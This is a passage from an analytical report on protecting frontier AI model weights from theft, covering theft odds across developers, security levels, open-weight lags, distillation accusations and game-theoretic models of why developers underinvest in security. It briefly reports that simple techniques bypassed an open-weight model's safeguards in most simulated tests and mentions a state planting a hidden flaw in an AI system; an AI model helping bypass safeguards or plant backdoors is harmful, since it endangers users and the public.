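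If several thieves each want a copy, the expected number of thefts may matter as well as the chance of at least one. In the four-developer example, suppose that each company faces its own potential thief, who cannot switch targets. The expected number of thefts is 4 × 0.3, or 1.2 a year. It falls to 0.93 if one developer improves its security and to 0.12 if all four do, so one developer achieves exactly a quarter of the possible reduction. If thieves can switch targets, one developer acting alone does not reduce the expected number of thefts, however many thieves there are. Two such thieves would obtain an average of 0.6 copies a year as long as at least one developer had not improved its security.

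How much an additional copy matters depends on who has the first one. *Superintelligence Strategy* regards theft by a rival superpower as concerning, but argues that publicly releasing a model that can help with weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat. It proposes defending against insiders and well-resourced terrorists, because it considers protection against the most capable states implausible. A state that steals a model has good reason to keep it secret, so a second theft by another group would still add to the danger. After a public release, anyone can download the model, so stealing a similar one from another developer adds little danger.

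### A developer with a clear lead

Now suppose the models differ in value. A thief with time for one attempt values the leader's model at 100 and the next-best model at 60, and has a 30% chance of stealing either. Multiplying chance by value gives an expected gain of 30 from the leader and 18 from the runner-up, so the thief attacks the leader. If the leader cuts the chance of theft to 3%, the expected gain from attacking it falls to 3, and the thief switches to the runner-up. An attack still happens, but the thief's expected gain has fallen by 40%, from 30 to 18.

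The reduction depends on how much more the leader's model is worth than the others. If the runner-up's model were also worth 100, the thief would switch to it and lose nothing, as DeepMind's argument implies. If the other models were useless to the thief, the leader alone could cut the thief's expected gain from 30 to 3. When the models are equally valuable, all four developers have to act to achieve the same tenfold reduction.

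The "only if all" claim therefore fails when one developer is the sole leader, at least if "all" means every frontier developer. The claim could still hold if Google's "relevant organizations" are only those that have a model at a critical capability level. Under that reading, a company that alone has passed the automation threshold is the only relevant organization. But its security then does not depend on what others do, so there is no collective-action problem until a competitor catches up.

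The longer a developer's lead lasts, the more its security lowers the total risk. Suppose that one of the four developers in the example reaches a dangerous capability six months before the other three. If its yearly risk of theft is 30%, the chance of theft during its lead is 1 − √0.7, or about 16%. If its yearly risk is 3%, the chance is about 1.5%. When the others catch up, their weaker security adds to the total risk. Over the full year, the leader's improvement cuts the chance of at least one theft from 59% to 43%. If all four had the capability from the start, the same improvement would cut it from 76% to 67%.

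Claude Mythos Preview was a real but narrow example of such a lead. Mosk reports that, in an evaluation by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it scored 57.2 on a test of how well AI models can develop working attacks on software flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best public model from another American developer, scored 40.7. A thief who wanted Mythos Preview's level of skill could not have obtained it by stealing GPT-5.5. However, the comparison covers only public models, and a competitor might have had a stronger model that it had not released.

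Mosk's results also suggest how much a few months of exclusive access can help. Compared with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic excluded, the firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and took no longer to fix them. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch. Most of the decline was in flaws that attackers were already exploiting when they were disclosed. The number of exploited flaws did not change, so the lower share does not mean fewer attacks overall.

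These estimates have limits because Anthropic chose the firms and Chinese firms disclose flaws under different rules. But if the gains were real, they depended on attackers not having the same model. That depended on Anthropic's security during those months, and better security at OpenAI or Google would not have helped.

Delaying the first theft can be valuable even when the developers are equals. Assuming the risk in the original example is constant over time, the first theft comes after an average of 8.4 months when no developer has improved its security, 10.9 months when one has cut its risk to 3%, and more than eight years when all four have. One developer's improvement gains only two and a half months, but defenders could use that time to fix software or prepare safeguards. It would not delay the first theft if the thief could always turn to the least secure developer.

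Stronger security may also give developers more reason to race. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that winning a race to build advanced AI is worth less if competitors can easily steal the winner's weights, and that strong security would make the lead last longer. The post presents this effect as plausible rather than likely, and it does not conclude that better security is harmful on balance.

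### Published models of weight theft

There appears to be no published formal model in which several AI developers choose their level of security and a thief then chooses which one to steal from. The closest work is *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which estimates how security would develop in AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress that follows two fictional companies, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent. In the scenario, the other companies are three to nine months behind OpenBrain.

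Dean adapted RAND's levels so that a developer reaches one if it has a 95% chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing its weights in under two months. He assumed that China would be about six months behind the American leader and that leading American companies would stay at level 2 until 2026. They would then move to level 3, partly because a lead in AI research can compound, which makes it worth protecting. In the forecast, China nevertheless steals OpenBrain's best model in early 2027 and narrows the gap significantly. OpenBrain responds by moving to level 4, and a government-backed effort to get from level 3 to level 5 takes about a year.

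Dean based several of these judgments on anonymous polls of security professionals, and the predicted date of the theft has not yet arrived. In his forecast, OpenBrain is the sole leader, so its security largely determines whether China gets the most advanced model. The forecast does not cover a case in which another American company has an equally good model and weaker security.

Simulation exercises provide weaker evidence. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which reports on games where participants acted out the development of advanced AI, lists the theft of weights or research secrets among the most common events in all the games. This suggests that people playing a competitor soon see theft as an attractive option. The games do not show how often real governments would succeed or whether they would switch to a less secure target.

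Formal models of technology races leave out theft. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that can trade safety for speed while developing a dangerous military technology. It finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning, and that learning about a rival's capabilities can raise or lower the risk. But stealing a model's weights gives the thief the capability itself, not just information about it.

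Models of attack and defence include the intruder, but usually only one target. Varian considered a defender and an attacker who each weigh the cost of effort against what they stand to gain. If effort costs the defender less relative to the gain, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter them. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), the defender first commits to spending on tests and repairs, and the attacker observes this before deciding how hard to search for a flaw. An exploitable flaw may not be worth looking for if the defender is likely to find it first or repair the damage quickly.

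In both models, a defender can reduce the risk by deterring attacks as well as blocking them. That is encouraging for a developer with a clear lead, but when several developers have equally capable AI models, an attacker who gives up on one company can still try another.

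## Which developers and which routes to the same capability must be covered

Whether the industry can ever meet DeepMind's condition depends on who belongs to the "entire frontier AI field", and Google doesn't list the members. DeepMind's reasoning suggests that an organisation belongs to the field, for a given capability, if a thief who failed elsewhere could get a comparable model from it with similar effort and without a long wait.

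Under this definition, which companies count depends on the capability. A company whose models are a year behind may count as a source of help with cyberattacks, because last year's model can be good enough for a criminal, but it doesn't count as a source of automated AI research if only this year's best models can do that work.

Google sometimes judges security by comparison with publicly available models only. Its other test, which covers any model of similar capability, fits this definition better because a thief can also steal an unreleased model.

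### Companies that hold frontier weights

The leading American companies clearly must be covered. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, every model at the frontier of general ability since 2023 has come from the United States. In spring 2026, Epoch AI gave similar scores on its index of general ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro (about 159), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (157), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 (156) and Meta's Muse Spark (155), with overlapping margins of error. A thief who wanted a model of that standard therefore had at least four possible targets. However, a model can have a large lead in one skill that a single score doesn't reflect, as Claude Mythos Preview did in hacking.

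Coverage should also include companies that hold copies of frontier models they didn't train. Developers rent computing capacity from other firms and sell access through cloud companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), for example, mentions customers who reach its Claude models through third-party cloud platforms. If the weights are on a host's servers, a thief can attack the host's staff and systems instead of the developer's. If a developer at security level 4 gives a copy to a host at level 2, the weights in effect have level 2 security.

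Hosts pose less of a coordination problem than competitors do. A developer can require strong security in its contract with a host, or keep its most dangerous models off servers it doesn't control, but it has no such power over a competitor. If a host runs several developers' models, one break-in could lead to the theft of all of them, but better security at that host would also protect them all.

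The case for covering Chinese developers is less obvious. Epoch AI found that their models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, so a thief who wants the most capable model has little reason to steal from them. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that most Chinese laboratories publish their weights, which means that anyone willing to accept an older model often has no need to steal one. But Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an online service. If a Chinese company reached the automation threshold and kept its model private, its security would matter as much as Google's.

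### Developers that publish their weights

Protecting an open-weight model from theft helps only until its developer publishes the weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Someone who stole the weights on the day of release would have had them at most 11 days before the public if Moonshot kept to its plan. American companies also publish weights, including Amazon (Ergo), OpenAI (gpt-oss-120b) and Google (Gemma 4), although these releases did not include their most capable closed models.

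Google may accept a lower level of security, even for a model at one of the two AI research thresholds, if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. A competitor with the same rule could publish the weights of a model that automates AI research and still comply with its own policy. Every other developer's level 4 security would then do little to keep that capability from thieves. An industry-wide standard against theft therefore needs a matching rule about publication, and version 3.1 of Google's framework doesn't propose one.

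The Chinese and American governments have shown little sign of imposing such a rule. Luong says China has "opted to go all in" on open AI. A commentator in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* interpreted a speech by President Xi Jinping as strong support for keeping models open. Washington debated a ban on open weights during the summer and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

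### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

In 2026, most estimates put the best open-weight models three to eight months behind the best closed ones. Researchers usually take an open model's test score and find when a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with an index of general ability. Mozilla compared the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete.

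Others concentrated on hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), used 70 short tasks and simulated attacks on company networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, partly with non-public questions.

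| Measurement | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka: general ability, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall | 93 days |
| Raschka: general ability, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 177 days |
| Epoch AI: general ability, since January 2026 | Average for the best models | 4 months |
| Mozilla: length of tasks, September 2026 | Best models | About 4.4 months |
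| AISI: hacking, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry: hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI: five fields, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones differ partly because they use different tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched closed models released about two months earlier, but on CAISI's benchmarks it matched one released eight months earlier. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, shows a similar pattern, with a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can fit their models to public tests, deliberately or not, so the longer estimates probably better predict performance on unfamiliar work.

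None of these measurements covers AI research directly. CAISI's closest test is probably a private one in which models rewrite software in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a well-known public set of science questions, the two were only six percentage points apart. The lag in AI research could therefore be longer than the lag on the general indices.

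It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. AISI found that the lag in hacking had narrowed from the six to ten months seen for most of 2025. But Epoch AI's estimates of the lag in general ability rose from around three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, according to its page *Open-weight models*.

### How long theft protection can matter

Once an equally capable open-weight model is available, a thief can download it instead of stealing a closed one. If that happens four months after the closed model's release, someone who steals the closed model one month after release gains three months of use that downloaders don't have, but stealing it after five months gains them almost nothing. Security can therefore protect a capability only until an open-weight model matches it, although a developer that keeps protecting its newest models can keep thieves permanently behind.

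The period can be short. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, could also build complete cyberattacks on its own. Simple techniques got around its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells closed models, and they don't show that GLM-5.3 is as capable at hacking as Mythos Preview. But Barry's measurement also implies a delay of only about half a year. According to Fasano and colleagues, defenders with early access to Mythos Preview used the time to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

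If a stolen model speeds up AI research, the theft can still matter after an equal model is free to download. Suppose again that the stolen model doubles the thief's pace of research, and that an equal model becomes free to download four months later. By then the thief has made eight months' progress. Even if everyone else then works at the same doubled pace, the thief keeps the extra progress. Preventing the theft would have prevented that lead, so protecting the weights for those four months can be worth a good deal more than a four-month delay.

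The published lags also measure something slightly different from what a thief needs to know. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, distinguishes how long ago the frontier was where the laggard is now from how long the laggard will take to reach today's frontier. Researchers usually measure the first, but a thief deciding whether to steal a model today cares about the second. The two differ when progress speeds up. If the leaders have made eight months of ordinary progress in the past four, a follower who is four months behind and still works at the ordinary pace needs eight months to reach their present position.

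The gap is probably longer for models that a company uses only internally. Raschka measures it from a closed model's public release, and he notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company used a model for three months before releasing it, and an open equivalent followed four months after the release, security would have mattered for seven months. Outsiders also can't query an internal model, which makes it harder to copy. And a developer that normally publishes its weights might withhold a model that could automate its own research, in which case theft could remain the quickest route to the capability for years.

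The gap could be shorter than this if the methods behind an internal model leaked, or if an open-weight developer had already found similar methods. But DeepMind's concern about AI research applies mainly to models used inside a company, and the lags measured between public models probably understate how long protecting those internal models would be useful.

### Distillation

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without having its weights, by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot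 and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic's evidence included internet addresses, shared payment methods and traffic that rose and fell together across accounts. Data attached to some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and other companies had seen some of the same activity on their own platforms. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. These details are specific enough to make the accusation credible, but Anthropic published only a summary of its evidence, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

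More accusations followed:

- In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses from Claude, as Ofonagoro (2026), in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, reported.
- On 8 September, the National Security Agency and other US agencies accused six Chinese companies, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026) adds that the agencies traced the practice back to at least 2024.
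- In the same month, Anthropic attributed campaigns to seven laboratories based in China. The news aggregator ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) mentions stolen credit cards and illegally obtained access keys.
- On 30 September, Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported a similar accusation by OpenAI against Moonshot.

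China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless and without legal basis. It described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers around the world, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) reported that Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment on the June accusation. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who saw the claim as an attempt to hold back China's technology. The argument that distillation is common does not address the more serious part of Anthropic's complaint, which is that the companies used fraudulent accounts to get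 around its restrictions.

It is unclear how much the accused companies gained from distillation, since the number of exchanges indicates only how hard someone tried to copy a model. Anthropic argues that the rapid advances of Chinese laboratories depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and uses this claim to argue for export controls on chips. By contrast, the newsletter Interconnects judges that distillation from American models contributed relatively little at most to Kimi K3, and credits Moonshot's work on data, algorithms and model design. EconoTimes points out that neither the US agencies nor Anthropic measured the role of distillation in China's AI sector as a whole.

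Weight security does not prevent distillation, which uses the answers that a developer's service gives its customers. Even if every frontier developer reached level 4, others could still copy their models' abilities this way. But distillers have to train their own model, and they can copy only abilities that show in the answers. They also can't distill a model that its developer keeps in-house. Theft of the weights is therefore the more serious threat for a model that automates AI research inside a company.

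### Leaked methods and independent development

A competitor who learns how a frontier model was trained can build something similar without its weights or its answers. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, stolen methods can improve several generations of models, and an employee can take a method to a new job from memory. Even if every developer guarded its weights at level 4, the ideas behind the models could still leak. Using those ideas still takes a great deal of computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

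A competitor may also make the same discoveries without any leak. Interconnects reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 came third on one general index, although Moonshot has far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI. If Interconnects is right about how Moonshot achieved this, better theft protection in the United States would have delayed Kimi K3 very little. A security agreement can't cover independent development, but it can still be useful, even though it can only delay thieves until a less protected developer, or one willing to publish, repeats the work.

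### Thefts on record

The weights of Meta's and Mistral's models leaked, and an engineer left Google with documents containing technical secrets about its chips. None of these incidents is known to have involved hackers copying the weights of a closed frontier model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed case of such theft as of December 2025.

The distillation cases, by contrast, are allegations of unauthorised access to a model's answers. They are based largely on the accusers' own records, and the Chinese government disputes them. If Anthropic is right about the fraudulent accounts, the companies used Claude without permission but did not obtain its weights.

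This record may be misleading about which route is more dangerous. Distillation sends many requests through the victim's own systems, where the victim can look for patterns. An intelligence agency that copied a set of weights once would leave far fewer traces.

### A state suspected of theft

Under a shared security regime, a government might promise to make companies in its own country guard their models, and promise not to steal models from other countries. It could keep the first promise while breaking the second. China, for example, has reason to protect its companies' private models against criminals, disloyal employees and foreign spies, even if its own intelligence services steal foreign models. Other countries would benefit from that protection if Chinese models became as capable as American ones.

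The promise not to steal is much harder to verify, because a successful spy leaves little evidence. Checking the promise to guard models is risky, because an inspector who learns enough to judge a data centre's defences also learns where they are weak. A state suspected of stealing could therefore join an agreement on how strong security should be, but other members would be unwise to show it how their systems work. The agreement would need a way to confirm security without giving a rival state's inspectors detailed access.

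A security regime that excludes China could still do a good deal to prevent theft, even by the Chinese government. A Chinese agency that wants a better model than any in China has to steal it from the companies that are ahead, and by Epoch AI's measure those have all been American since 2023. Weak security at Chinese laboratories therefore doesn't give it another source. In this case, DeepMind's "entire frontier AI field" consists of a few American companies and the hosts that hold copies of their models. That group is much smaller than the phrase suggests, and the US government has authority over all of the companies.

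Against criminals and terrorists, who may be content with an older model, the same regime would mainly delay access until an open-weight model caught up. At the rates measured in 2026, that would usually happen three to eight months after a closed model's release. The protection could also end abruptly if a Chinese developer reached the automation threshold and published its weights. Anyone with enough computing power could then use that model, and American weight security would matter only for better models.

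## Why a developer may not pay for high security alone

A handful of American companies own the models that the most capable thieves want. Even in a group this small, each company decides for itself how much to spend on security. It bears most of the cost, but much of the benefit goes to people outside the company.

### What levels 3 and 4 demand

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much money levels 3 and 4 would cost a frontier developer, but Gekker and colleagues think AI companies could reach level 3 in about a year and level 4 in two to three years, using only private investment. Three of them, including Gekker, work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, so they have a commercial interest in developers attempting these levels. If their time estimates are right, a developer at level 2 that waits until its model reaches the automation threshold before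 starting to upgrade will go two years or more without the security DeepMind recommends for such a model.

Much of level 3 involves hiring and buying. RAND's list includes a larger security team with experience of state-backed hackers, a programme for detecting disloyal employees, and outside experts who keep trying to break in. The developer also has to monitor its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners.

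Restricting access to the weights affects research more directly. Dean assumed that about 1,000 employees of a leading American company could work with its weights at the end of 2024. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can be secure only if this number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. As a compromise, RAND suggests that most researchers use the weights through software that lets them run experiments but not copy the files.

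At level 4, security starts to take priority over other work. RAND expects significantly larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than at the lower levels, and its list includes:

- a ban on unauthorised devices
- source-code audits of all the hardware in employees' devices
- occasional tests of employees' integrity
- background checks on investors
- a security team with the authority to refuse compromises that other departments want

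RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures they expected to do the most harm to productivity and company culture. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts "wrenching cultural changes" for any company that fully adopts level 4 or 5.

Slower research may be the largest drawback. If level 4 security slowed a company's research by 10%, the company would lose about five weeks of progress in a year. Four American companies had models of roughly equal general ability in spring 2026, so a five-week delay could make one of them fall behind the others. The 10% is illustrative, and the real figure could fall as AI does more of the work. Dean expected automation to let a leading company cut the number of employees with access to its latest research secrets from about 2,000 to 200.

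Anthropic (2026) reported that it had introduced ASL-3, the third level of its own safeguards, without waiting for competitors and at "reasonable costs". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes more difficulties. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest revision of Anthropic's safety policy but was writing for himself, recalls that the security work concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems. He worries that this drew effort away from routine improvements. Employees also disagreed about whether ASL-3 should stop a skilled insider with authorised access to the weights, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time available. RAND's level 3 does cover insiders, so Anthropic's experience mainly shows that security short of that level is affordable.

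Karnofsky is much more pessimistic about protection against states. He sees no plausible way for Anthropic to achieve it within two years without pausing AI development, possibly for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. This is compatible with the estimate by Gekker and colleagues that level 4 takes two to three years, because they don't claim that a company could keep developing and selling models at full speed during that time.

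### Level 5 and rising costs

In 2024, RAND judged level 5 "currently not possible" and said a developer would probably need help from the national security community to reach it. Gekker and colleagues later estimated that level 5 would take at least five years and require active government support, since a private company cannot run its own counterintelligence service. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who was also the first-named author of the RAND report, proposes government-owned data centres for reaching that level, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

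The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from frontier developers, is more ambitious. It wants developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. The group's draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for a network with no outside connections, in which any system that uses the weights directly would sit in an enclosed zone within a single building. Staff would have to carry large amounts of data between zones on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several data centres. The draft also leaves open whether a private company can vet its employees well enough without government help.

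Thiergart and colleagues say a primary use for level 5 is at a company close to fully automating AI research, but DeepMind recommends only level 4 at that point. If the Task Force is right about the threat, a company could pay for everything DeepMind recommends and a state that made stealing its model a top priority could still succeed.

Each level is also likely to become more expensive. RAND defines its levels by the attackers they should stop, so when those attackers get better tools, a developer has to add protection to stay at the same level. Gekker and colleagues warn that AI that can find and exploit software flaws on its own is arriving faster than most organisations can respond.

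A developer can use AI to find its own weaknesses before attackers do, but it has to pay for that too. Nevo expects defenders to adopt new tools more slowly than attackers, because defenders often have to evaluate the tools, get approval and coordinate before putting them into critical systems.

### What the developer gets back

RAND notes that companies have always had a commercial reason to secure their models. Controls on staff and networks can protect research methods along with the weights. RAND estimates that a competitor without the past year's improvements in methods would need about three times as many chips to match the developer. Limits on how fast data can leave the network do little to protect methods, because a valuable one may fit on a single page.

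Some customers will also pay for security. RAND's level 4 includes FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for cloud services that handle unclassified data, so part of the work could help a company win government contracts. But most customers probably care more about their own data than about the developer's weights, so a company can often satisfy them without restricting its researchers' access to a model.

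How much a developer gains by protecting its lead depends on what a thief would do with the model. A competitor could use a stolen copy to take customers, but an intelligence agency that kept its copy secret might cost the developer nothing, and the developer might never learn of the theft. Any gain also lasts only until an open-weight model catches up.

Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden flaw in an AI system for use in a future war. The flaw doesn't affect the company's profits until the war. Harm from weight theft can be delayed, spread across many people and hard to trace, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the general point that companies have less reason to prevent harm with any of these features.

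Suppose a theft would cost the company 10 and everyone else 90, and better security would cut the chance of theft from 30% to 3%. The expected gain is 2.7 for the company and 27 for society as a whole. If the security costs 5, it is worth buying for society, but the company has no financial reason to buy it. This would be true even if the company had no competitors.

So an agreement that served only developers' interests would leave part of the shortfall in place, because that part doesn't come from a failure to coordinate. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in an economic model of a company that provides a language model and the firms that build on it. Even when the company and the firms coordinate to maximise their joint profit, they aim for less safety than would be best if consumers' interests were also counted.

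### Free-riding and assurance

Free-riding means benefiting from something that others pay for without contributing to it. It explains a developer's weak security only if the developer benefits from its competitors' security even when its own is weak, and is better off not paying for strong security than joining them. A developer that declines to pay because its spending alone would achieve nothing is not free-riding.

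Two simple games show the difference. In both, two developers decide whether to adopt high security, which costs each developer 10 and brings it a private gain of 6, so neither would pay for it for that gain alone. The games differ in the shared benefit, such as a lower risk that a hostile state obtains a powerful model.

In the assurance game, each developer receives a benefit of 8, but only if both adopt high security. In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer that adopts high security gives a benefit of 3 to itself and 3 to the other.

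| Choices | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both adopt high security | 6 + 8 − 10 = 4 each | 6 + 3 + 3 − 10 = 2 each |
| Only one does: result for that developer | 6 − 10 = −4 | 6 + 3 − 10 = −1 |
| Only one does: result for the other developer | 0 | 3 |
| Neither does | 0 each | 0 each |

In the assurance game, a developer that stays out while the other acts gets nothing, so it can't free-ride. If it expects the other to act, it prefers to act too and get 4 instead of 0. If it expects the other to stay out, it prefers to stay out as well, because acting alone would lose it 4. Both acting and both staying out are therefore stable outcomes, and two developers that both want high security can still go without it because neither trusts the other to act.

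In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by staying out, whatever the other does. If the other acts, it gets 3 by free-riding instead of 2 by acting too. If the other doesn't act, it gets 0 by staying out instead of −1 by acting alone. Both developers therefore stay out and get 0, although each would get 2 if both acted.

Google says its recommendations will be effective only if the entire field applies them. Taken literally, this describes an assurance game, in which developers hold back because they lack confidence that the others will act. If one developer's security achieves nothing for society while another's is weak, nobody can free-ride on a competitor's effort. Google also calls the safety of frontier AI a global public good, which is consistent with an assurance game because a public good can be a benefit that appears only when everyone contributes.

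It can be hard for a developer to be confident that others will act, especially in a larger group. In the assurance game, acting is worthwhile if the chance that the other developer will act is above one half. If a developer has three competitors and all of them have to act, the chance that all three will do so must be above one half. If their decisions are independent, each must be at least 79% likely to act, since 0.79³ is about one half. A higher cost also raises the confidence required. If better attackers pushed the cost from 10 to 13, two developers that both acted would still gain 1 each, but one acting alone would lose 7, so each would have to be at least seven-eighths sure that the other would act.

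Inspections that prove a competitor has adopted high security are enough to solve the assurance game, because the other developer then does better by adopting it too. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer with the same proof only learns that it can benefit from the competitor's security without paying for its own. Developers in that position need enforcement, such as a penalty for not adopting high security. With the numbers above, any penalty larger than 1 would make high security the better choice whatever the other developer did.

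Two developers that deal with each other for years might both keep paying for security without an outside enforcer. If each would stop paying once the other did, a company that stopped first would gain 1 in the first year and lose 2 in every later year. But this works only if each company notices when the other stops, and weak security may stay invisible until someone steals a model.

The SL5 Task Force's plan to prepare for high security now and switch it on later suits the assurance game well. Suppose that preparation costs 2 of the total 10 and that a developer pays the other 8 only once its competitor is ready. If the competitor never gets ready, the developer loses 2 instead of 4, so it needs only a one-third chance that the competitor will prepare, instead of a one-half chance. Preparation would help less in the prisoner's dilemma, because a developer that was ready would still prefer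 to let the other go first.

### Which game developers are in

Real thieves don't always choose the least secure developer, so the situation is probably somewhere between these two games. In the earlier example, four developers each have an independent 30% risk of theft per year. If all four cut their risk to 3%, the chance of at least one theft per year falls from 76% to 11%. Suppose this reduction is worth 8 to each developer, and smaller reductions are worth proportionally less.

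| Developers already secure | Fall in total risk when one more acts | Shared benefit to the developer that acts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 percentage points | 1.1 |
| One | 13 | 1.6 |
| Two | 18 | 2.2 |
| Three | 25 | 3.1 |

With a cost of 10 and a private gain of 6, each developer has a net cost of 4. If all four acted, all would be better off, since each would gain 8 for that net cost of 4. But even the last developer to act would gain only 3.1 by doing so, which is less than its net cost, so it would stay out, and so would the others. This is a four-player prisoner's dilemma. If thieves always targeted the least secure developer, the whole benefit of 8 would depend on the last developer acting, and the same costs would produce an assurance game.

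DeepMind's claim and its use of the term "collective-action problem" therefore both make sense, but the remedy depends on how easily thieves can switch targets, which DeepMind doesn't discuss. Developers need more confidence in one another when switching is easier, and more enforcement when it is harder, at least while the net cost stays high.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* gives a clear example of the free-riding that DeepMind's claim rules out. In the paper's model, a provider's spending on safety protects every firm that uses its language model. Each firm aims for a certain total level of protection and pays only for what the provider hasn't supplied. As the provider spends more, the firms spend less, and eventually nothing, but total protection never falls. Weight security works differently because Google's security measures don't protect the copy of a model on OpenAI's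 servers.

For lower levels of security, there may be no collective-action problem. Anthropic introduced ASL-3 and Google raised its recommendation for misuse risks to level 2+, both without waiting for other companies. Either the private gains covered most of the cost or the companies were willing to pay the rest. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that companies are unlikely to adopt levels 4 and 5 unless the government requires and helps all of them to do so. The paper offers no calculation, but the large sacrifices that RAND expects at level 4 make this plausible.

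### Interdependent security and tipping

In *Interdependent Security* (2003), Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal studied companies whose safety depends partly on what others do. Their main example is an airline that can pay to screen the bags its own passengers check in, which removes the danger from those bags, but may still load a bomb in a bag transferred from a less careful airline.

Suppose a disaster would cost an airline 100, and screening bags costs 15. If the airline doesn't screen, there is a 20% chance that one of its own bags causes a disaster. If a partner doesn't screen, there is a 50% chance that one of the partner's bags does. When the partner screens, the airline should too, because it pays 15 to avoid an expected loss of 20. When the partner doesn't, its bag would destroy the plane half the time anyway, so the airline's screening prevents an expected loss of only 10, which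 is less than it costs. With three partners that don't screen, it would prevent an expected loss of only 2.5.

Both airlines may therefore screen, or neither may, as in the assurance game. Kunreuther and Heal also found that when companies differ, one or a few of them can tip the rest into investing. Once these companies invest, the others face less danger from outside, so their own security becomes worth paying for without anyone forcing them.

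The four-developer example can tip in the same way if the net cost of high security is lower, say 2 instead of 4. The first developer to adopt it would gain a shared benefit of only 1.1 and the second 1.6, so neither would adopt it out of self-interest. The third would gain 2.2 and the fourth 3.1, both more than the cost. If two developers went ahead at a small loss, or because a large customer paid them to, the other two would follow. Once all four had high security, none would want to drop it. An industry-wide standard might then need to bind only some of the companies at first.

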